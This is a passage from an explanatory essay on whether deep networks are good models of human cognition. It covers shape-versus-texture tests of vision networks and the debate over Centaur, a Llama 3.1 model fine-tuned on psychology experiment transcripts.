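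Since 2008, the linear theory has made the comparison with statistics closer by showing that a deep network learns the modes of a singular value decomposition, which statistics packages use routinely. But a package calculates all the modes at once, while the network learns them one after another and makes temporary errors. A statistician could imitate an early stage of learning by keeping only the two strongest modes, and would get the same output of 0.5 for whether salmon can fly. However, the package doesn't explain why a learner should have only those two modes at that stage.

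### Prediction and controlled experiments

The dispute has since moved to much larger networks, which often predict behaviour and brain activity better than any earlier model. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions on large collections of photographs are poor evidence that a network sees as people do. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network may predict people's responses while relying on different features from those people use.

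Suppose people recognise objects by shape, a network recognises them by texture, and the two cues give the same answer in 95 out of 100 photographs. The network will agree with people on about 95% of the photographs. If an experimenter makes pictures in which the cues conflict, the network and people will agree on none of them.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this kind of experiment in 2019 with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the skin texture, about 96% matched the shape for people, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Training the network on pictures with altered textures raised its figure to about 81%. By 2023 a Google network with 22 billion adjustable numbers had reached 87%.

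Tal Golan and colleagues replied to Bowers that neural networks can express many hypotheses about vision, so a failed test rules out one network and helps researchers choose the next. Researchers improved the reading model in a similar way. But by the same reasoning, a successful test supports only the network tested. A higher score also doesn't explain why people rely on shape, though comparing networks that differ only in their training might.

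### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues took prediction much further with Centaur, in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, including the odd-one-out task. The transcripts contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on. It gave the option each person chose a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a familiar task's structure or the story around it. They presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

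*Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that Centaur captures cognition. In its tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could give reaction times of one millisecond. A transformer can access every digit in its prompt, so it doesn't have to lose any of them. The digit result is especially hard to reconcile with the claim because Centaur's training had included an experiment on people's memory for digits.

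Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using the instructions. When they replaced a task description with an instruction to choose a particular option, its answers still tended to match what people had chosen in the original task. A person who understood the new instruction would have followed it. Centaur had apparently learned regularities in the transcripts that allowed it to predict choices without identifying what the participants were trying to do.

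Some of Centaur's success may also come from being given each person's earlier choices. If someone repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, whatever the task is. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur act as a participant, continuing from its own choices instead of a person's, and its behaviour diverged systematically from people's.

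Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a simpler model, a use McCloskey might have approved of. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing experts' ratings. A language model generated the hypothesis that people counted the favourable ratings and consulted the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this strategy did not. People sometimes followed the best expert even when most of the others disagreed, so the researchers revised the strategy to mix the two rules. The revised model predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and it was short enough for a psychologist to read, criticise and test on new people.
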